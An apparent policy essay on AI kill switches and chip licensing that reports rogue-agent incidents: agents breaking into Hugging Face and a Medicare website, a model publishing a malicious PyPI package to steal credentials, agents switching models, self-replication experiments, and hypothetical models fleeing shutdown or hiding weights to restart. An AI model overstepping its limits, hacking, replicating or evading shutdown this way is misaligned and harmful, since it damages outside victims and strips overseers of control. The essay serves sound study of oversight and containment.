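OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to make the connection, but its agents had been misbehaving for much longer. They first got onto the internet without permission on May 26, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to wipe an improvised message board that the agents used to cooperate, and by July 8 the agents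 had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

OpenAI took longer to discover what another agent had done in Australia. In an internal test, it had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. On June 18, the agent got past the blocks on a statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10. It attributed this further delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It said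 it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days if both dates are given in the same country's time.

The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, and they opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia took the website offline on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September 19.

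Nobody has established whose AI agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the agents made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts on May 28 and June 9. The research lab Transluce, which told the government about the activity on September 28, found it consistent with earlier behavior by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link it to the company.

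| Target | Activity began | Developer identified its agent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Medicare statistics website | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to 8 weeks |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 | Not established | Unknown |

In the formula for the stopping delay, these times are part of D, the time to detect the behavior and decide. With 12-hour licenses, agents like those in the July attack could have run for up to nine and a half days. One-hour licenses would have cut that time by only about 5 percent. Faster detection would therefore help far more than shorter licenses.

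OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and may find the next incident sooner. In this incident, it could search its own records of what the agents did, and it gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. An authority searching for a stolen copy would not have access to such records on the thief's server. It would have to rely on traces left on victims' systems, so it would probably take longer.

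### Where the models were running

The agents acted on other organizations' computers, but the models behind them almost certainly ran on OpenAI's. Both the Hugging Face and the Medicare incidents began in internal tests. OpenAI stopped the test runs in response in July, and it later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, according to an update to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's accounts mention no copy of the weights anywhere else. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI agents have already broken into systems and broken out of a test environment, but calls full escape hypothetical.

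An agent can do damage on another continent while depending on a server that its developer can switch off. The agent needs new output from the model for each decision, so it can't make any more decisions once the model stops. Programs it has left on other machines may keep running, but they can't generate new plans.

OpenAI could have stopped the July attack with an ordinary command if it had known about it. The case is therefore a much stronger argument for better monitoring than for licensing chips.

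In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI describes a narrower loss of control, in which the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines, the simulated computers on which agents carry out their actions. It doesn't say that the agents controlled the machines holding the weights. If they had controlled those machines, they might have been able to block the stop command or send out a copy of the model. OpenAI is now tightening access to its weights, so it evidently takes this risk seriously.

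### From an attack to a chip

To refuse a license, the authority has to know which chips the rogue instance is using, and the victim usually can't provide this information. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not who was running the agent. The attack also relayed traffic through an account at another company. An investigator would have to find out who owns the address that the victim saw, which customer used it, where that customer's traffic came from, and which servers ran the model. Each step depends on a company, possibly in another country, having kept records and being willing to share them.

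Even the developer may have no fixed list of chips to give the authority. A large AI service distributes requests among many servers, and each server works for many users at once. An agent that takes 200 steps might use dozens of servers. If the authority halts one of them, the agent's next request goes to another, and the other users of the halted server lose their work. Forlini reports that about 700 agents took part in the July attack, so an authority that could act only on chips might have had to halt much of the service. When a developer hosts the model, stopping the account or the test run makes more sense.

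A stolen copy that has a server to itself is easier to match to particular chips. Suppose the authority has traced one to a data center with 12,500 servers of eight chips each, but can't tell which server it is on. It could refuse renewals to half the servers and see whether the rogue behavior stops, which would show which half holds the copy. It could then repeat the test, halving the remaining group each time, and find the server in 14 rounds, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. With 12-hour licenses, the search would take at least a week if the authority waits for all the old licenses to run out in each round. It would waste about as much computing time as halting the whole site for one round, because a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

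The search fails if the copy stays quiet for a few days or moves to another server. The copy may not have to move itself. The Indian Express (2026) points out that large data centers have backup systems to preserve work during an outage, and such a system could restart the rogue copy on a server that still has a license. The authority might then have to halt the entire site.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, halting all 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. Halting ten suspected sites of that size for a week would cost $336 million. A government would readily pay either amount to prevent a catastrophe, but these figures exclude losses to hospitals, banks and other customers. In an article carried by the Arizona Daily Star, Vermeer points out that anyone using a kill switch would want to act quickly and be fairly sure that it was necessary. He thinks government staff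 would find this harder than the model's operator would. The operator can also usually stop a much smaller group of machines, which is another reason to work through the operator whenever it cooperates.

### Chips outside the scheme

At first, nearly all AI chips would be outside a licensing scheme, because manufacturers would have sold them before it began. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that the world's AI chips had more computing power than 15 million Nvidia H100s.

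This stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Other estimates roughly agree. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which corresponds to a doubling time of 7.6 months. A November estimate puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months.

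If all new chips comply and owners keep all their old ones, the share of computing power outside the scheme after t months is

2^(−t/9)

After 24 months this is about 16 percent. A doubling time of 10 months would leave 19 percent, and 12 months would leave 25 percent. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they aren't statistically significant.

The share can be misleading, because the uncovered chips all still exist. At this rate, the 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 would become about 38 million by January 2027, when the table assumes the scheme starts. The last column assumes that a tenth of all new computing power doesn't comply.

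| Date | Total, in millions of H100 equivalents | Uncovered if all new chips comply | Uncovered if a tenth of new computing power doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 38 | 38 (100%) | 38 (100%) |
| January 2028 | 96 | 38 (40%) | 44 (46%) |
| January 2029 | 241 | 38 (16%) | 58 (24%) |
| January 2030 | 608 | 38 (6%) | 95 (16%) |

With perfect compliance, the uncovered share falls to 6 percent in three years. That is still 38 million H100 equivalents, two and a half times what the world had in January 2026 and enough for more than four million eight-chip servers. The small share is reassuring if the danger is a project that needs a large part of the world's computing power, but much less so if the danger is one rogue copy on one server.

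The amount of uncovered computing power shrinks as owners retire old chips. If they scrapped 10 percent a year (an invented figure), 31 million H100 equivalents would remain after two years. The scheme might lead owners to keep old chips longer, because a chip that needs no license would become more valuable to anyone who wants to hide their activity. A firmware update could cover some old chips, but only if their owners installed it.

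If the first compliant chips went on sale in January 2029 instead of January 2027, the uncovered stock would be much larger, at 241 million H100 equivalents. This delay is quite realistic, given CNAS's estimate of how long leading firms would need to develop adequate protection.

#### Makers who don't take part

Old chips eventually wear out, but a manufacturer outside the scheme keeps making new ones. In the last column of the table, the uncovered amount grows from 38 to 95 million in three years, and it would keep growing as long as the market did. In the long run, therefore, getting every manufacturer to join matters more than dealing with the chips already sold.

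Nvidia's participation would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped two million H100 equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, AMD and Huawei also have their own chips. Axios reports that CNAS suggested countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips contain the mechanism.

A purely American scheme could still apply to most new AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. But the scheme would leave out Chinese-made chips in Chinese data centers. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, but that is far more than a single rogue copy needs.

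#### Home computers and small models

Supporters of chip controls generally want to exempt personal computers, which is reasonable because few people would accept a government license on their laptop. This exemption matters little for the largest models, which don't fit on a home computer. A model with 397 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes even if each weight is compressed to half a byte. But a model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes with the same compression and fits on an expensive gaming graphics card.

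This gap is more serious the more small models can do, and they are improving. An authority could extend the scheme to gaming cards, but it would then have to license millions of households to stop a few copies.

### Public weights

The AI blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that the AI Kill Switch Act in effect gives models with public weights special treatment because they can't have a kill switch. This seems right, but including them in the bill would achieve little for the same reason.

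A chip license could stop a public model on a covered chip, as it would any other model. But public weights make uncovered chips more dangerous. To run a closed model on an old server with uncovered chips, someone would have to steal the model first, which good security may prevent. Anyone can run a public model on the same server within hours, so every sufficiently powerful uncovered chip is a potential host.

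Since a developer can't recall published weights, it has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough.

### Agents that switch models

Stopping a model may also fail to stop the agent that uses it. As Nguyen warned, the harness can switch to another company's model, and it may keep the agent's notes, passwords and unfinished tasks. In September, Collins (2026) reported in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that the testing lab Irregular had observed agents switching models without being told to.

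Suppose an agent is carrying out an attack using a model from company A, and A blocks its account at noon. At 12:01 the agent's harness connects to company B, which doesn't know about the attack. The original instance has stopped, but the attack continues. To end it, B and every other company the agent might try would have to recognize the agent. A could warn them, but an agent that has opened accounts under different names won't be easy to recognize. Switching companies may at least leave the agent with a weaker model.

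A company can instead cut off the access an agent needs. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, Axios reports. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, which may be true inside a customer's own systems. The switch also works regardless of which model the agent uses, but it can't cancel passwords the agent has stolen from somebody else.

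### Whether a model could find computing power of its own

Chip licensing is most useful if a model can leave its developer's machines and keep running elsewhere. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described this as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. At that time, the threat mostly concerned future models.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, but cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. One of its tests, RepliBench, separately measures skills such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent in 15 of the test's 20 groups of tasks, but the score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of independent attempts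 has about a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of solving the task at least once in ten tries. A real escape would also require a model to use all of the skills in succession.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence, in which a model had to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. The first percentage in the table follows Air and colleagues in excluding runs in which the model refused to take part, while the second counts those runs as failures.

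| Model | Released | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Public weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

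Refusals offer some protection when the developer controls the model, but little when the weights are public, because anyone who has them can retrain the model not to refuse.

The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied a public Qwen model. Their results show that they can set up a copy, but not that they could escape from their developers. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The chain would have finished long before a 12-hour license expired.

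Air and colleagues made the task easy. Each target had one simple weakness, no defenses, and a chip powerful enough to run the model. Outside the experiment, machines with such chips are rarer, and their owners usually guard them. The researchers also counted a copy as successful once it answered requests, and ended the chain after the third new machine. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about how models might obtain computing power, but almost none about whether they could keep it once an owner noticed that someone else was using an expensive server.

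Other researchers have built a prototype virus that runs AI models on the computers it infects, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Such a virus doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no company can cut off its access to the models.

In October, Anthropic published experiments on self-replication using cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process. The public model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic predicted that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, but expected them to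 spread slowly.

Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin is right that a lab demonstration isn't an emergency, but chips take years to design and replace, so a government that waits for a real case before starting a licensing scheme will be too late to use the scheme against it.

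Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger one level of stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases.

If replication becomes practical, the authority can reduce the number of copies without stopping them all at once. The number grows only if each copy makes more than one working copy, on average, before it halts. In the later stages of the experiments with a larger Qwen model, about 6 percent of attempts succeeded, so each copy would need around 17 attempts against equally easy targets to replace itself. Short licenses could reduce the number of attempts, but only if the authority knows which chips to refuse. Because a hijacked server has a legitimate owner, it will keep renewing its license until somebody notices the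 intruder.

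## What happens when the conditions fail, and which measures remain

If the owner of a hijacked server keeps renewing its license, the rogue copy can keep running even when the chip, the keys and the license check all work. The authority does not know about the copy, and the failure of that one condition out of seven is enough to prevent a shutdown.

### How failures combine

If each of the seven conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding in an emergency, and the conditions were independent, the chance that all of them would hold would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the probability for any of the conditions.

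Since failures are usually linked, the true figure could be higher or lower. Suppose each of the seven conditions fails in ten out of 100 emergencies. If all the failures fall in the same ten emergencies, perhaps because one corrupt chip maker causes them all, the scheme works in the other 90. If no two failures coincide, the scheme fails in 70 emergencies and works in only 30. The overall figure could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent.

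An opponent who looks for the weakest condition can lower the figure further. If a scheme covers 90 percent of suitable chips, a copy that lands on a random chip has a 90 percent chance of being covered, but a thief who can choose the chip will choose an uncovered one, which reduces the chance to zero. Repeated attempts also lower the figure. If an opponent attacks each of the seven conditions three times, and each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the scheme has about an 11 percent chance (0.9²¹) of surviving all 21 attempts.

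This affects where an authority should spend its money. If failures are random, raising the probability of any one condition from 90 to 99 percent raises the probability that all of them hold from 48 to 53 percent. But strengthening the other conditions achieves very little against an opponent who can find the weakest one.

Not every rogue model works against the people trying to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial incidents, in which the AI system does this, from accidental ones, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. The calculation that assumes independent failures suits accidents better, although one network outage can still cause several failures at once.

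### Late stops, missed copies and false reports

The seven conditions also fail with different results, and the authority is much more likely to notice some of them than others.

| Result | Typical causes | What the authority notices |
|---|---|---|
| The copy stops late | Slow detection, long licenses, saved-up licenses | The harm continues for a while and then ends |
| Some copies keep running | Uncovered chips, removed checks, a stolen signing key | Perhaps nothing until a surviving copy acts again |
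| Legitimate systems halt | A network outage, a false tampering alarm, a mistaken refusal | Complaints within hours |
| The authority believes everything has stopped when it hasn't | Forged reports from chips, a company that can confirm only what happened on its own machines | Nothing |

A late shutdown may be tolerable if the running copy does a fixed amount of harm per hour, but if it uses the delay to make more copies of itself, the shutdown will miss some of them.

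Shutting down legitimate systems can also help an attacker, because defenders use AI too. In a USA Today article carried by the Arizona Daily Star, Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, said that AI can find and fix vulnerabilities in badly written software, and that a kill switch could take this defense away. If an authority refused to authorize a popular model anywhere during a cyberattack, both the attacker and the victims might lose the use of it.

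Complaints will probably put the authority under steady pressure to make licenses longer and alarms less sensitive. In a year with no rogue models, it will hear from every hospital whose model it halts by mistake, but nobody will report a check that has silently failed. With no visible failures of this kind, it will struggle to justify refusing.

### When a broken switch is worse than none

A false report does the most damage when it influences what people allow beforehand. Suppose an authority will accept a 1 percent chance per year that a copy goes rogue and nobody can stop it. Without a shutdown scheme, it permits only uses of AI with at most a 1 percent chance per year of producing a rogue copy. Then it adopts a scheme that it believes works 95 percent of the time, and permits uses with a 20 percent chance, since 20 percent of 5 percent is 1 percent. If the scheme really works 48 percent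 of the time, the chance of an unstoppable rogue copy is 20 percent of 52 percent, or about 10 percent, which is ten times the risk the authority meant to accept.

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. If the authority had kept its original limit, the same poor switch would have roughly halved the risk, to 0.52 percent, so the harm comes from relaxing other precautions because of the switch.

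Something similar happened in Anthropic's tests. The company measures how well its models can hack by having them attack fictional companies, without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, thought the environment had no internet access, but it did, and three models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on July 24, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs.

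Regularly paying skilled outsiders to attack the scheme is probably the best protection against false confidence in it. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. A licensing authority could hide test copies on licensed chips and count how many it managed to stop. This would test the scheme only against methods the testers thought of, but it would still be far better than assuming the switch works because nobody has needed it.

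### Whether an imperfect switch deters

Supporters can answer that an imperfect switch is still useful because it makes misuse harder and less attractive. They can point to phone kill switches, which let owners lock stolen phones remotely. California began requiring phones to have the feature turned on by default in July 2015, and smartphone theft in San Francisco fell by 50 percent between 2013 and 2017.

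The switch could plausibly have this effect despite its weaknesses. A phone receives the lock command only when it is online, and a thief who signs it out of the owner's account before it locks can keep using it. But suppose a stolen phone sells for $300 if it works and $30 for parts, and owners lock 80 percent of them. The thief can then expect $84 per phone instead of $300, which makes stealing phones much less profitable.

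The San Francisco figure is weak evidence on its own. It compares one city before and after, so it can't separate the switch's effect from those of changes in policing or the market for used phones. Half of the period also came before the law took effect, although some phones already had the feature.

Even if the switch caused the whole decline, the result carries over better to smuggled chips than to rogue models. A smuggler, like a phone thief, wants to sell the goods, and buyers will pay less for a chip that may stop working. Someone who steals a model's weights to attack a power grid doesn't care about resale and may need only one working copy. Under a licensing scheme, that thief would also have to find a server the scheme doesn't cover, which might stop an amateur but probably not a government.

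Emergency measures might also deter a model, if it can plan that far ahead. Gruetzemacher argues that credible measures make it harder for an AI system to plan a takeover with any confidence. He adds that the threat isn't credible if the measures would ruin the country that used them, so he wants governments to prepare food supplies and power systems for a shutdown.

But deterrence works only on a system that has something to lose. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a model in a similar position that decides to flee because designing a successor that shares its goals seems too risky. If such a model expects to lose everything by staying, a switch that works 95 percent of the time may not deter it, because a 5 percent chance of escape would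 still look better than none.

### What a halted instance leaves behind

Even a perfect switch can only prevent further actions and cannot undo what the model has already done, as one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July shows.

In its setup instructions, the fictional company in the test directed new employees to install a software package from PyPI, a public website for Python software, but the package did not exist. To break in, the model, Mythos 5, created a malicious package with that name. It found a free email service, used it to open a PyPI account and uploaded the package to the real website.

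The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used those credentials to get into more of the company's systems.

If someone had halted Mythos 5 one minute after it published the package, the 15 systems could still have downloaded it from PyPI's servers, and the hidden code could still have sent out the credentials. After publication, only the use of the stolen credentials needed the model. PyPI's security systems ended the spread by removing the package, which no license or command to Anthropic's machines would have done.

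Stolen credentials stay dangerous until someone revokes them, and a victim who hasn't noticed the theft has no reason to revoke them. When Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27, the two it could reach had not detected the activity.

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a rogue system into containment, which stops it from acting freely, and neutralization, which removes it. If the authorities lift containment before neutralizing the system, it can act freely again. He describes a hypothetical system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the model. Gruetzemacher admits that a model spread over such devices might be extremely slow, and nobody has reported anything like this. But a simpler version of the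 problem would affect any licensing scheme, because a copy of the weights stored on a licensed server can start again as soon as the authority resumes normal license renewals. He suggests restarting data centers in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them in it until someone has checked them.

### Measures at a single site

For a copy of the model that licensing can't stop, the simplest measure is to cut power to the building where it runs. The authority has to know where the copy is and have jurisdiction over the site, or get help from the country where the site is located. Cutting the public electricity supply isn't enough, because data centers have batteries and generators. Someone also has to make the operator shut those down, or enter the building and do it. The shutdown also stops the work of every other customer in the building.

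Cutting the network instead leaves the machines running, so investigators can study the copy and customers don't lose data in memory, though they still lose access to their services. The copy can keep attacking other machines inside the building, and a single forgotten mobile or satellite connection may let it reach the outside. If the authority isn't sure it has found every connection, cutting the power is safer.

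#### Revoking credentials

Revoking credentials does less damage, and it works wherever the model is running. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services as part of their effort to breach Hugging Face. If the owners had revoked those logins, the agents would have lost that way in, even if nobody knew whose agents they were.

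An account's owner can revoke stolen credentials only after learning that they are exposed, and legitimate programs that use the same credentials then stop working until someone issues new ones. A company that isn't sure which credentials the model has taken may have to replace them all, which can interrupt its business for days. The model can also look for other logins or for weaknesses it can exploit without a login.

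#### Searching the clouds

If nobody knows where a copy is, the authority can ask cloud companies to look for it. These companies can see which customers rent enough chips to run the model, how busy those chips are, where the customers' data goes and who pays. With legal permission, the companies could also search unprotected storage for files whose hash matches that of the weights, although this finds only exact copies.

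A rogue copy is hard to find because it looks much like any other AI service. Suppose one of a company's 100,000 suitable servers hosts a rogue copy, and the company runs a search that catches 95 percent of rogue copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of other servers. The search will probably flag the rogue server, but it will also flag about 1,000 others. Halting them all would harm many customers, and examining each one would take time and intrude on customers' privacy. A precise clue from a victim, such as an internet address and the minute of the attack, would narrow the search more than a better scanning program would.

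A search also needs every large cloud company to cooperate, and it doesn't reach private servers or home computers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends that governments improve information sharing before an emergency, including by tracking computing resources. With a current list of large clusters and contacts at each, a search could begin within hours.

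### Global options

Measures at single sites stop being practical once copies are running in many countries. Gruetzemacher expects few cases between one data center and many, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread well beyond two or three.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use against a rogue AI on its own and at short notice: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI programs that would fight the rogue one. Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI threatens the government's survival or human well-being on a large scale, since nothing less could justify the damage these options could cause.

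#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimeter wire and ruin small components connected to it. Vermeer doubts that it would reliably destroy data centers. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, which would put about 50 volts across the same wire, and modern electronics often have some built-in protection.

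Each explosion also produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse attack would make sense only if the pulse disabled the AI's hardware, the United States had enough suitable warheads, and the attack did more damage to the AI than to the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating against what looked exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks these conditions are extremely unlikely to all hold, especially for a global attack. If the authorities know where the targets are, he thinks cutting power to a data center cluster or a region would probably be better.

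#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to prevent copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three methods, which could be combined.

| Method | What it needs | How a capable AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routing information that large networks use to find one another | Control of nearly all the main backbone companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
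| Shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of all 12 organizations that run them, nine of which are American | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and near-unanimous international agreement | Use satellites, private cables and whatever connections remain |

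He thinks the second method may be the most feasible, but it would be slow because many computers keep copies of the address records. Most lookups would probably keep working for a day. The third method could disrupt most traffic by targeting the 10 to 20 busiest meeting points and key groups of cables, but it would not cut every connection.

All three would severely damage finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. None would remove the AI from machines it already occupied, and people would have to organize the rest of the response without the internet.

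A shutdown would also work badly alongside chip licensing. Chips that renew their licenses online would halt as those licenses ran out, including chips that defenders were using. Chips not covered by licensing would keep running, and the surviving copies would most likely be on those.

#### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's last option is to release programs that spread from machine to machine the way the rogue AI does. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would take up computing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

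The vermin and the hunter would both need to break into other people's computers, and the vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Designers would want a way to switch the vermin off afterward, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first. The restrictions that keep a hunter under human control could similarly make it too weak to win. But its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

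Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would use them to clean up after containment, because they don't immediately cut off the power, chips or connections that a rogue system needs.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may be ineffective against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so it is essential to prevent such a crisis, and countries should plan and coordinate before one occurs. His reasoning is convincing for the options he examined, but he deliberately left out local measures and any that require lengthy negotiation with other countries. His pessimism therefore doesn't extend to governments that have agreed in advance to cut off particular data centers.

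### Plans made before an emergency

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades a loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control is very damaging, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A shutdown scheme mainly reduces persistence. To limit severity, Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access it needs for its task, which helps even if every later attempt to stop the system fails.

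They also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. A plan needs a rule for when to act, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher proposes such a rule. He sorts measures into those that affect at most a single data center, those that shut down cloud regions or parts of the network, and those that shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. The authorities would move to a more drastic class when the incident's damage roughly matches the damage that the measures in that class would do.

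This keeps the response in proportion, but the response could come too late if the authorities count only damage that has already happened. If total damage doubles every day, it is still under $8 million one week before it reaches $1 billion. A better rule would compare the cost of acting now with the damage the authorities expect if they wait, even though that estimate will be much less certain than a count of past damage.

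For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. If the breakers are compromised, they should disconnect the system. For adversarial incidents, he wants officials to decide on each measure and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Someone has to tell the two kinds apart while the incident is under way, but his plan does not cover detection.

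A RAND exercise suggests how hard that would be. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, in which participants played the US president's senior national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had already spread that far.

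The scenario's designers decided how far the agents had spread, so the exercise is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is. It is better evidence of what officials would need first. Participants wanted to know who was attacking before deciding whom to call or what to switch off. Their priorities for preparation were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.
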